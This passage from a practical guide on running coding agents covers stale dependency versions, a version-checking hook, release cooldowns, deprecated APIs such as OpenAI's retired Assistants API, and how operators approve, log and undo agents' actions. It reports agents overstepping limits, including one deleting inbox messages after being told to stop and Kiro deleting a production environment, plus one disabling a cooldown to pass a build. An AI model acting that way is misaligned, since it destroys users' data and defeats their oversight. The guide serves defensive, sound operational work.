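For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which fetch the latest release by default. Looking up the version doesn't always help. DeepSeek twice queried an outdated search index, and in another run it saw that the newest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

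The study did not check how many of the stale versions had known flaws, so its rates can't be compared with the 2.46%. It also used only ten tasks per ecosystem, all built around very popular packages.

### A hook that blocks stale versions

YUL is also the name of the hook that Sharma and colleagues built to prevent stale versions. In their example, an agent is about to write a Python manifest with these three lines:

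```
numpy==1.26.4
pandas<3
numpyfast==0.3
```

Before saving the file, the harness runs the hook, which looks up each package on PyPI. The latest numpy is 2.5.4, so the exact pin is stale. The latest pandas is 3.0.6, which the range excludes. There is no package called numpyfast, so the model invented the name.

The hook blocks the write, and the harness returns a message to the model. It gives 2.5.4 as the version for numpy and "at least 3.0.6, below 4.0.0" as the range for pandas, and it asks for a real package in place of numpyfast. Suppose the agent decides that it doesn't need a third package and tries again:

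```
numpy==2.5.4
pandas>=3.0.6,<4.0.0
```

The hook checks the file again, finds nothing wrong and lets the harness save it. The hook also checks commands. It would block `npm install react@19.3.1` if a newer release existed, but it allows `npm install react` because that installs the latest release.

With the hook installed, the agents moved to the latest release in 39 of 42 stale Opus runs (93%) and 52 of 54 stale DeepSeek runs (96%). Most of these stale runs again involved GitHub Actions. Among the rest, the hook corrected 10 of 13 for Opus and all 25 for DeepSeek.

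Two of the failures happened because DeepSeek distrusted the hook. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and in 11 runs it suspected a prompt injection, reasoning in one that "v7 doesn't exist". Usually it checked and accepted the suggestion. Opus never raised this suspicion. Opus's harness labels such messages as coming from a hook, and its standing instructions are to treat hook messages as the user's. DeepSeek's harness returned the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying the source. Operators who write their own hooks should label the messages clearly.

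In two more runs, the hook missed the dependency because it was in an unusual part of a Rust manifest. A hook that reads files can't cover every format. Some older Python projects build their dependency list by running code, and no program can read that list reliably without running the code.

### When the latest version is the wrong one

In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up their login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. During that time, a hook that requires the latest release would have rejected the safe older version of chalk and directed the agent to the malicious one.

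A *cooldown* is a rule against installing a new release until it has been public for a set number of days. This gives other people time to find and remove a malicious release. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff, an advocate of cooldowns, examined ten attacks and found that in eight of them the malicious release was available for less than a week. A seven-day wait would have avoided those eight. Ten attacks are a small sample, but the chalk case suggests that even a one-day wait can help a lot.

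Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's *update bot*, which opens pull requests to upgrade old dependencies. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the projects had set a cooldown, a delay before Dependabot proposes a newly released version. Seven days was the most common setting, at 64.3% of the general delays. In July, GitHub made three days the default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Dependabot still opens pull requests for security updates immediately. Tanaka and colleagues warn that their data don't show which of the two periods is better.

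Dependabot's cooldown delays only its own pull requests. An agent that runs `npm install` bypasses it, so an operator also needs a cooldown in the installer or the registry proxy. *Package managers need to cool down* reports that pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm all added installer cooldowns between September 2025 and February 2026. According to JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*, pnpm 11 blocks releases less than a day old by default, while npm's cooldown is off until someone sets it. The setting is in minutes in pnpm and in days in npm, so an operator who writes "7" for both gets only seven minutes of protection in pnpm.

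Cooldowns can also break a build. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes a Dependabot pull request that failed because pnpm rejected a transitive dependency as too new. Waiting a day and rerunning the build should solve this. But an agent told to make the build pass may instead set the cooldown to zero with a single command. The agent should therefore not be able to change this setting, as with the one for install scripts.

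The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to cooldowns because anyone who waits relies on someone else to discover the attack. If early users find most attacks, making everyone wait a week would just delay discovery by a week. A universal wait would delay discovery very little if security companies that scan each release as it appears find most of them. Probably both groups find malicious releases, so the strength of the objection depends on which finds more. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* adds that waiting gives people time but doesn't make a release trustworthy. Sonatype sells a product that quarantines suspicious releases, but the point is right, since an attack that stays hidden longer than the cooldown gets through.

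Datadog, a monitoring company, notes that a cooldown does not protect against accidental flaws in older releases. It can even prolong exposure to them, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and a bot that exempts only announced security fixes will hold that release back with the others.

The other objection to always taking the latest version is compatibility. In the example manifest, the hook called for numpy 2 instead of numpy 1 and pandas 3 instead of an older version. Either upgrade is harmless in an empty project but could break working code in an existing one. Sharma and colleagues measured whether the agent ended on the latest release and did not test whether existing programs still ran. As they describe it, the hook also checks every dependency in the manifest. In an old project, this safeguard could have a side effect of its own, because an agent adding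 one line might have to upgrade forty other packages first.

Agents sometimes choose an old version deliberately. In a task that had to work with Java 7, both models pinned the programming language Kotlin at 1.5.32 or 1.6.21 in most runs, and DeepSeek chose its version by building with successively older releases. The operator should be able to exempt such a pin from the hook and record the reason, so that the next maintainer doesn't remove the pin.

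Sonatype estimates that always upgrading to the latest version costs about $29,500 and 314 hours of work per application, nearly five times as much as upgrading only where nothing breaks. These figures are at most a rough indication, because they come from Sonatype's own cost model and Sonatype sells the cheaper method. Despite the cost, Sonatype also found large security gains from always taking the latest version.

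### Which version to choose

The right version depends on why the agent is changing it.

For a security fix, the agent should check the published advisory for the affected versions and the first release that fixes the flaw. It should then take the smallest upgrade that removes the flaw, preferably within the same major version, and run the tests. For the icon package, that means going from 2.3.0 to 2.3.4. A release named in the advisory should skip the cooldown, but any other release should wait, because an attacker can call a malicious release a security fix. If the only fix is a new major version, a person should decide whether to start that upgrade now or switch off the affected feature in the meantime. A person should also decide what to do when no fix exists, as with about 13% of the vulnerable versions that agents chose in the study by Singla and colleagues. The project may then have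 to replace the package.

Ordinary updates are less urgent. The agent should take the newest release in the current major version that has passed the cooldown and has no known flaw. For the icon package this is 2.9.1, which is two months old. Moving to 3.1.0 should be a separate task, because someone has to change the code that calls the renamed function. An agent working on something else should report that an ordinary update is available instead of installing it, so that the maintainers don't have to review an upgrade they didn't ask for.

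When a package is new to the project and has passed the checks on its name and publisher, the latest major version is usually right, because no existing code depends on the package. That version must support the project's version of the language, and the release must have passed the cooldown. The agent should look up the release in a vulnerability database and let the package manager write the version instead of typing one from memory. If the package manager would pick a release that is still in its cooldown, the agent should specify the previous one explicitly. The agent should include the lockfile in the same pull request as the new dependency.

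### When each safeguard acts

| Safeguard | When it acts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before the model writes a version | Whatever the model forgets or ignores |
| Package-manager command | When the agent adds the package | Versions typed by hand, incompatible releases |
| Hook | Before the harness saves the manifest or runs the command | Formats it can't read, faults it doesn't look up |
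| Cooldown in the installer | During installation | Older flaws, attacks found after the wait |
| Scanner | When someone opens the manifest or proposes a change | Unpublished flaws, code that has already run |
| Update bot | On a schedule, after the code is in the project | Everything that runs before someone merges the update |

Prompts take the least effort of these measures. Sharma and colleagues mention an Open Source Security Foundation guide that recommends telling assistants to "prefer the latest stable release", which they consider too weak. They may well be right, but they compared their hook only with no hook and didn't test the prompt, so it's unclear how much the hook would improve on it. Their results suggest that telling assistants to add every dependency with the package manager's own command would be more useful. That instruction can't help with GitHub Actions, where a hook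 has the most to correct.

A *scanner* compares the versions in a project with a database of known flaws. Red Hat (2026) describes one that underlines vulnerable versions when a developer opens the manifest in an editor, but when an agent does the work, quite possibly nobody opens the file. Singla and colleagues recommend scanning every pull request, which doesn't depend on anyone opening the file. By then, the agent has probably installed the package and run its code. A hook can query the same database earlier. With a few changes, it could also enforce the cooldown and the exemptions instead of YUL's rule that every version must be the latest.

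Update bots come last, and they depend on people to act on their requests and warnings. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which projects that received automated pull requests upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects without them, though maintainers merged only about a third of the requests. A project keeps running the old version until someone merges the request. A version with no known flaw today may have one next year, after the agent has finished and its hook no longer runs. An update bot or a scheduled scan can still find the flaw then, but someone must still be there to read the warning.

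## Avoiding deprecated packages, functions and endpoints

The current version of a package can have no known flaws and still contain functions that its maintainers plan to remove. The operators of a web service can also plan to shut down an endpoint. Code that depends on either works when the agent finishes but breaks later, often when someone else is maintaining it.

### Five conditions and their signals

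People use "deprecated" loosely for almost anything old. The conditions below are worth separating because they call for different responses.

| Condition | Meaning | Effect on existing code | Usual signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | The maintainers advise against using it and may remove it | Still works | Registry flag, warning, changelog, HTTP header |
| Yanked | The maintainers have withdrawn one release, usually because of a fault | Depends on the registry | Registry flag |
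| Archived | The maintainers have closed the project | Still works, but gets no fixes | Notice on the repository or registry page |
| Unmaintained | Nobody is working on it | Still works, but gets no fixes | Often only an old release date and unanswered bug reports |
| Removed | It no longer exists | Fails | An error, such as 404 from a web service |

Registries differ in how they handle yanked releases. On PyPI, installers skip a yanked release unless the manifest pins exactly that version. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, still installs one if the project's lockfile already lists it. RubyGems stops serving yanked releases, so a build that depends on one fails.

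An agent can check whether an npm package is deprecated with `npm view <name> deprecated`, which prints the maintainers' deprecation message if there is one. Registries don't flag individual functions. Java and Rust compilers warn about deprecated functions during compilation, and Python libraries usually warn at runtime. Often only the changelog says which version will remove the function.

An *endpoint* is the web address at which a service accepts one kind of request. Its owner can announce its end in the headers, the lines of information that come with every HTTP response. Dalal and Wilde (2025), in *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field*, define a standard header for this, also known as RFC 9745. An older header called Sunset, from RFC 8594, gives the time at which the endpoint is expected to stop working. A response might contain these two lines:

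```
Deprecation: @1767225600
Sunset: Wed, 30 Sep 2026 23:59:59 GMT
```

The first line gives the date of deprecation in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 1 January 2026. A client that reads both lines on that day has about nine months to change. Dalal and Wilde also define a link to further information, which may explain how to migrate. All of this is optional, so a response without these headers doesn't show that the endpoint will last.

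A project can usually keep installing an old package version for years after newer versions have dropped a function, but an endpoint runs on the service owner's machines and stops working for everyone at once when the owner switches it off.

### Why models write old calls

A model's training data doesn't include recent releases or deprecations. It also tends to contain more examples of a deprecated function than of its replacement, because every existing program and tutorial uses the old function when the replacement appears, and many never change. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated calls.

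The replacement may later be deprecated too. The machine learning library PyTorch replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. If a model was trained on code from all three periods, its training data includes examples that present each function as correct.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this leads models to choose deprecated functions. They collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from eight Python libraries, then found 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other. They cut each piece off just before the call and asked seven models to write the next line. The table shows how often three of the models chose the deprecated function, counting only answers that used one of the two functions.

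| Model | Code that had used the old function | Code that had used the replacement | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350m | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The seven models chose the deprecated function 25–38% of the time overall, but this figure depends on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from outdated code. The first two columns are more informative. Models mostly followed the style of the surrounding code, so an agent working in an old project will probably add more deprecated calls to it. Even in up-to-date code, models chose the deprecated function 9–18% of the time.

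Some of the "deprecated" answers may have been right. A project pinned to an old release of PyTorch can't use a function that was added later, and the prompts didn't state which version the project used. The models are also several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

The share of old calls in existing code only partly explains how often models use deprecated functions. In the sample, old calls made up 45% of the scikit-learn code and 42% of the PyTorch code, yet models used deprecated functions at most about 20% of the time for scikit-learn and 50–70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues suggest that PyTorch was harder because it had moved many functions to a new module without changing how programs used them, so the surrounding code gives the model little hint about which name to write.

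*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. For functions that had changed over time, accuracy fell towards the most recent versions, and the distance to each model's training cutoff didn't account for the decline. Newer models did better, but even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on changed functions than on unchanged ones. They rarely chose a function from the wrong version. More often, they chose the right function but gave it arguments from another version.

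### What documentation and feedback change

Cipollone and colleagues found that telling the agent which version the project uses had no measurable effect for any model family. Giving it a description of the function that the code needed raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. But the description also made clear what the programmer wanted, so the gain doesn't show how far documentation corrects outdated knowledge.

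In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of help separately. They wrote 328 short Python problems, each tied to a particular library version, and ran the models' code against hidden tests in that version. When one problem asked for a chart in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn, GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with `bw`, which that version had replaced with two other settings. The library versions dated from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training, but leading models still solved only 48–51% of the problems without help.

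| Help | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error from a failed test | GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| Retrieved documentation | GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| A place to run code, for an agent that could already search the web | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.7% | 55.3% |

Web access alone made little difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 45.1% of the problems without tools and 44–47% as an agent that could search but not run code. Claude Code, which had both a terminal and the internet, scored 48.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as the model scored by itself. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may use their tools better. Cipollone and colleagues tested newer models but gave them no tools, so there is little evidence on how well current agents perform with access to documentation.

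The documentation result probably underestimates what good documentation can do, because the search found only about half of the relevant pages. But even when a model is given the right page, its code may not run. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models a description of each of 270 library changes, all made after the models' supposed cutoff. The models adopted the change in 74.64% of their answers, but only 42.55% of those answers ran, so roughly a third of all answers did both. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Reasoning prompts, such as asking the model to check its code against the documentation and correct it, raised the share by about 11 points.

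Code examples seem to be the most useful part of a documentation page. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) summarises a study of 1,017 functions from less common Python libraries, in which removing the examples cut accuracy from 66–82% to 22–39%. An agent that shortens a long page to save tokens should therefore keep the examples.

The largest gains in GitChameleon came from error feedback, but a deprecated call produces no error until someone removes the function. Until then, it returns the right result and the tests pass. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and a working call gives it no reason to suspect one. If the test output is "42 passed, 3 warnings", the agent reports success despite the warnings.

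### The end of the Assistants API

Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI retired its Assistants API, which many programs relied on. The API let developers store an "assistant" on OpenAI's servers, with its instructions and a choice of model, and send it users' questions. In March 2025, OpenAI released a simpler replacement, the Responses API, and announced that the old one would shut down in 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified developers on 26 August 2025 that it would remove the Assistants API on 26 August 2026. OpenAI (2025) repeated the date on its developer forum and linked to a migration guide. In the notification e-mail, which a customer of another company posted in *Deprecation Notice*, OpenAI added that the API would get no new features or models. The API kept working throughout the year. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that it was shut down on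 the planned date.

Suppose the newspaper's operator asked an agent in May 2026 to build a bot that answers readers' questions about deliveries. The agent chose the Assistants API, which appeared in many examples, although OpenAI had deprecated it nine months earlier. The newspaper wasn't yet a customer when OpenAI sent its first e-mail about the deprecation. The bot answered correctly and passed its tests.

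For each question, the bot's code uses the Assistants API to create a conversation on OpenAI's servers, start a "run" in which the assistant works on the answer, and check once a second whether the run has finished.

On 26 August the bot's first request fails, probably with a 404. If the agent wrote no error handling, readers see a broken page. If it wrote a general handler that replies "Please try again later", readers keep retrying without success, and the operator may not hear about the failure for a while. A retry loop would not help, because a 404 from a retired endpoint is permanent. The newspaper's tests may still pass on 27 August, because tests of web clients commonly use a stand-in that returns a prepared answer instead of contacting the real service.

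Somebody at the newspaper has to repair the bot. The agent's run ended in May, and OpenAI doesn't edit its customers' programs. The new call is short:

```
response = openai.responses.create(
    model="gpt-6-astra",
    input=[{"role": "user", "content": question}],
    conversation=conversation_id)
```

But the new code also needs the instructions stored in the old assistant. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a forum user reports the day after the shutdown that every attempt to read them returned a 404. A former colleague had written the instructions by hand in OpenAI's dashboard, and nobody had kept a copy. Another user complained that the e-mails announced the end of the API but not the deletion of content. A third, who knew about the deprecation but hadn't realised that their own product used the API, recovered the instructions from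 logs.

The first user had also asked OpenAI's documentation assistant for help. It recommended the retired endpoint.

Some people couldn't repair anything themselves. OpenWidget, which sells a chat tool for websites, had built its product on the Assistants API and decided not to support the replacement. Its notice *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) told customers on 19 August that the feature would stop working six days later and that they would lose access to their chat history.

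Developers who followed the migration guide closely may have to migrate twice. The guide recommends turning each assistant into a stored "prompt" object, but OpenAI has also scheduled those objects for shutdown on 30 November 2026. The guide warns about this. Keeping the instructions in the program's own code avoids the second migration.

### Checks before and after the agent finishes

An agent should check which version of a library the project has installed, for example with `pip show pandas` or in the lockfile, and then read the documentation for that version. Documentation websites usually open at the latest version, which may lead the agent to replace a working call with one that the installed version lacks. Python's `help()` prints the documentation that came with the installed package, which is safer to use but often has fewer examples.

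The next step is to make deprecation warnings fail the tests. Python hides most of them by default, and the test program pytest lists them after the results without failing the run. Running `pytest -W error::DeprecationWarning` turns a deprecated call into an error, which gives the agent the kind of feedback that helped most in GitChameleon. For Java, the compiler options `-Xlint:deprecation -Werror` have a similar effect.

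An old project may have hundreds of such warnings, many of them from inside its dependencies, where the project's maintainers can't fix them. The operator can record the existing warnings and fail the tests only for new ones. The setting also misses deprecated calls in code that no test runs, and deprecations that libraries announce under another warning category, such as Python's FutureWarning. As with cooldowns, the agent shouldn't be able to change the setting.

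If the old and new names are known, ordinary software can catch deprecated calls without waiting for a warning. Wang and colleagues replaced the deprecated name as the model wrote it and let the model fill in the rest, which fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls from the open models. Instructing the model to use the new function worked less well. The researchers judged the repaired code by its similarity to the original programmer's code and didn't run it, so a project that uses this method still needs its tests.

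Web services need a different check, because the model normally receives only the body of a response. The harness should look for Deprecation and Sunset headers on every response to an agent's calls, and add a short note to the tool result the first time an endpoint sends one. The newspaper's bot runs without an agent, so its own code has to log these headers and alert someone.

A program can request OpenAI's list of models and read an optional field called `shutdown_date`. Checking it daily adds almost no overhead. OpenAI does not offer an equivalent for its other endpoints.

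Someone should record each removal date in a shared file, with the places that use the component and the person responsible for replacing it. A scheduled program can then open a task three months before that date. The entry needs rechecking when the task opens, because the recommended replacement can change. In early August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, which was due to shut down on 11 December. By mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. By 1 December it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

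When a deprecation notice arrives, the operator should search all existing code for the old name, including settings files, scheduled jobs and older projects. A plain text search misses some uses, because a Python program can import a function under another name and a program can assemble a web address from parts while it runs. Logs of outgoing requests will show those addresses, along with requests from forgotten products. The operator should also search instruction files for agents, since agents that follow an old example there will keep making new deprecated calls.

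### When to keep a deprecated component

Replacing everything deprecated at once would be a mistake. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (Mahmud et al., 2026) describes a common case in which an app has to run on phones whose Android version lacks the new function. Developers therefore keep both the old and new calls and add a check that picks the right one for the phone. An agent that deletes the old call during a clean-up would break the app for people with older phones.

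Keeping a deprecated package can also be reasonable if it still gets security fixes, or if the project using it will shut down before the removal date. An archived package that does one small job and never handles outside data may be safe for years. In each case, the project's maintainers should record why they kept the package and when they will review that decision. These exceptions don't apply to deprecated endpoints, because the service owner decides when an endpoint stops working.

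Migration can also cause harm. In Mahmud and colleagues' example, the deprecated function returns a phone's external storage folder, and its recommended replacement returns a folder that belongs to the app. If an agent switches functions without moving any files, the new code will run without an error, but users may find their saved documents missing.

A replacement can also cost more. For GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's recommended successor was GPT-6.1 Terra, which TecAdmin lists at four times the price for input and two and a half times for output. The cost of a job that uses 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month would rise from $45 to $150 a month. The smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost $15, if it is good enough for the job. Some old settings also stop working. GPT-5 accepted `minimal` as a reasoning effort level, but TecAdmin doesn't list it for Terra or Luna, so changing only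 the model's name may cause errors.

OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. This works for requests that only read or generate text, but requests that send e-mails or make payments need a test account, because running both versions would perform each action twice. The comparison takes time, which is the main reason to start months before the shutdown date. As with ordinary updates, an agent that finds a deprecated call during another task should usually just report it.

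## Approving, logging and undoing changes to outside systems

How closely an operator should check an agent's action depends largely on how much anyone could do to fix it afterwards. If an agent calls a deprecated endpoint, the operator usually has months to repair the code, but if it emails the wrong attachment to 400 subscribers, there is no time to correct the mistake.

### Four classes of action

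A *read* changes no stored data. The operator can completely undo a *reversible write*, but can only make up for a *compensable write*, as a refund makes up for a charge. After an *irreversible write*, the operator can do little except warn people or apologise.

*POLAR* (2026) gives a stricter definition from research on automated planning, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on what the state includes. If the state includes only a hotel's reservations, cancelling a booking restores it. If it also includes the guest's bank balance, cancelling doesn't restore it when the hotel charges a cancellation fee. If it includes what people know, a message can't be reversed once somebody has read it.

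| Tool call | Class | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Read | None needed | Load on the site |
| Query customer records | Read | Delete the agent's copy | Copies in logs or at the model provider |
| Edit a file under version control | Reversible | Restore the old version | Little, if nobody used the edit |
| Change a support ticket's status | Reversible | Set the old status again | Notices that the change triggered |
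| Create a server | Compensable | Delete it | Charges for the time it ran |
| Book a refundable hotel room | Compensable | Cancel it | The fee, guests turned away |
| Charge a customer's card | Compensable | Refund the money | Days without the money |
| Send an email | Irreversible | Send a correction | Whatever the recipients read |
| Publish a package | Irreversible | Withdraw the release | Copies already installed |
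| Delete a database that has no backup | Irreversible | Rebuild it from other records | Lost data |

The class depends on the operator's preparations as well as on the tool. Deleting a database is nearly reversible, but only if a recent backup exists. When a protective step such as a backup or an access check failed in tests by Ma, Li and colleagues (*The Detour Is the Danger*, 2026), agents went ahead without it in 41 of 249 runs.

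A person should check the classes assigned to tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label tools by their consequences, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation of rules that blocked one kind of action at a time, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. A tool that runs shell commands can't have a single class, because a command may list files or delete them. If a tool's class is unclear, the operator should choose the more serious one.

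### Narrow keys and previews

The first control is a short-lived key that gives access only to what the task needs, as with cloud accounts. Everything else stays protected even if every later check fails. The model doesn't need to see the key. In *GoEX*, an early design for a program that carries out agents' actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest giving the model a dummy key and keeping the real one outside the model.

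Short-lived keys can prevent an agent from undoing an action. If the key for booking a hotel expires after an hour, the agent can't use it to cancel the room the next day. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found none that measured rollback after an agent's authority had lapsed. One solution is to give a separate clean-up program a key that permits only cancellations.

The next control is a preview of the action's effects. Some services offer a *dry run*, which tests a request without carrying it out. Patil and colleagues propose that services extend this to show the resulting state, so that the user can approve it first. Existing dry runs often show much less. A dry run for starting an AWS server, for example, checks only whether the key permits it.

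If a service has no useful dry run, the harness can build a preview from read requests. Before a deletion, it can list the exact records, their owners and the date of the last backup. "Delete 212 contacts, 9 of them created by other teams" is much easier to judge than a raw command. The preview can go out of date while the approver is reading it, so the harness should repeat the reads just before acting and ask for approval again if the result has changed. It should also ask again if the agent changes the request.

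### Why people stop reading the prompts

Requiring a person to approve every action may be less safe than it sounds, because most people soon approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, while an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

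An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer. But neither point readily explains why refusals fell as sessions went on.

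Software practitioners describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 of them about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate their own care, so the true figures could be worse.

Some approval prompts are also hard to judge even when the user reads them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in production systems show only a one-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. Of those 105 reports, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't explain the command's effect.

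Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily stop them from approving excessive actions. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones they saw. Others first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but approved 67% of the excessive actions shown to them. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act.

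The excessive action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have wanted. Without it, the approval rates fall to 32% and 61%. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

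### Choosing what needs approval

To save people's attention, the operator can let the agent carry out ordinary reads and reversible writes without asking, and allow compensable writes up to a set cost. Irreversible writes and any action that affects people outside the task should need approval. Reads of private data need a separate rule. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

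The harness has to enforce these rules. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

Asking users to approve a plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans over the design of the work rather than its dangers, but the rejections still suggest that people read plans. Approval should cover only what the plan explicitly states. If a plan mentions "tidying up old records", the harness should still ask before the agent deletes 212 contacts.

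An automatic reviewer can check the actions that nobody has time to read. Anthropic's reviewer is a second language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems customers use).

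One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automatic reviewer for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when the agent's work affects other teams. This seems sensible, since colleagues and strangers haven't agreed to let him skip manual approval.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an AWS outage the previous December. Several anonymous Amazon employees, cited in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, said Kiro was working autonomously when it found a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, affected a service in parts of mainland China.

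Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and saying that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Amazon said the interruption was brief, prompted no customer inquiries, and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for examining AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. The post doesn't give the length of the interruption or describe what Kiro did.

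The two accounts are largely compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive repair and a badly configured role can let it carry that repair out. The Verge adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. If so, the approval rule existed but the production system didn't enforce it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, a remedy that fits either account.

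The harm to customers was probably modest. Anyone in the region who relied on Cost Explorer to watch an agent's spending would have been unable to see it for a while. Outsiders can't settle the remaining differences between the two accounts, because one comes from anonymous employees and the other from Amazon, whose product is in question. GeekWire notes that the Financial Times reported at least two outages caused by Amazon's AI tools, while Amazon calls the claim of a second one entirely false.

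Later problems at Amazon's online shop are weaker evidence about agents. Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, blames AI-written code for a six-hour failure in March 2026 that led to an estimated 6.3 million lost orders. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineering team's mistake caused that one.

### A log of every outside request

A log should link each request to an outside system to an agent, a task and an operator. Without these links, an operator with 20 agents on one account may see that someone cancelled a booking but not which agent did it or why. The invented entry below records a hotel reservation.

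```
time:      2026-11-03 09:14:07 UTC
operator:  local newspaper, travel desk
task:      travel-0412
agent:     booking agent, run 7
key:       hotel-booking, expires 10:00
approved:  J. Ortiz, 09:13:40
request:   reserve one room, 14 November, $180
result:    confirmed, reservation H-417
undo:      cancel H-417, $20 fee, until 12 November
```

The harness should write the log, because a model may describe its actions wrongly. It should record each request before sending it and the result afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, the log shows a request with an unknown result, and someone can check with the outside service whether it went through. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log.

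The reservation number lets the hotel find the booking in its own records. Patil and colleagues suggest that agents also send each service a session identifier to show which requests belong together. The service could then use a transaction number to reverse a whole group of requests. These identifiers would also help the service owner trace a request to its source after an incident.

A harness log may show a script that sends 500 requests as a single command. To capture the individual requests, the operator can send all of the agent's network traffic through a gateway that keeps its own record. The harness log can also expose sensitive data, because requests often contain names, messages and keys. The harness should leave out the keys, and the operator should limit who can read the log and how long the company keeps it.

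### Three ways to undo a change

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system's state, which the operator can restore after a mistake. Restoring one works well on a system that only the agent uses, but it can do further damage on a shared system. If an agent corrupts an online shop's database at 9 a.m. and the operator restores the 8:55 snapshot at 11, the shop loses every order placed since 8:55. Snapshots also cover only systems that the operator controls, so they can't remove a booking the agent made in a hotel's system.

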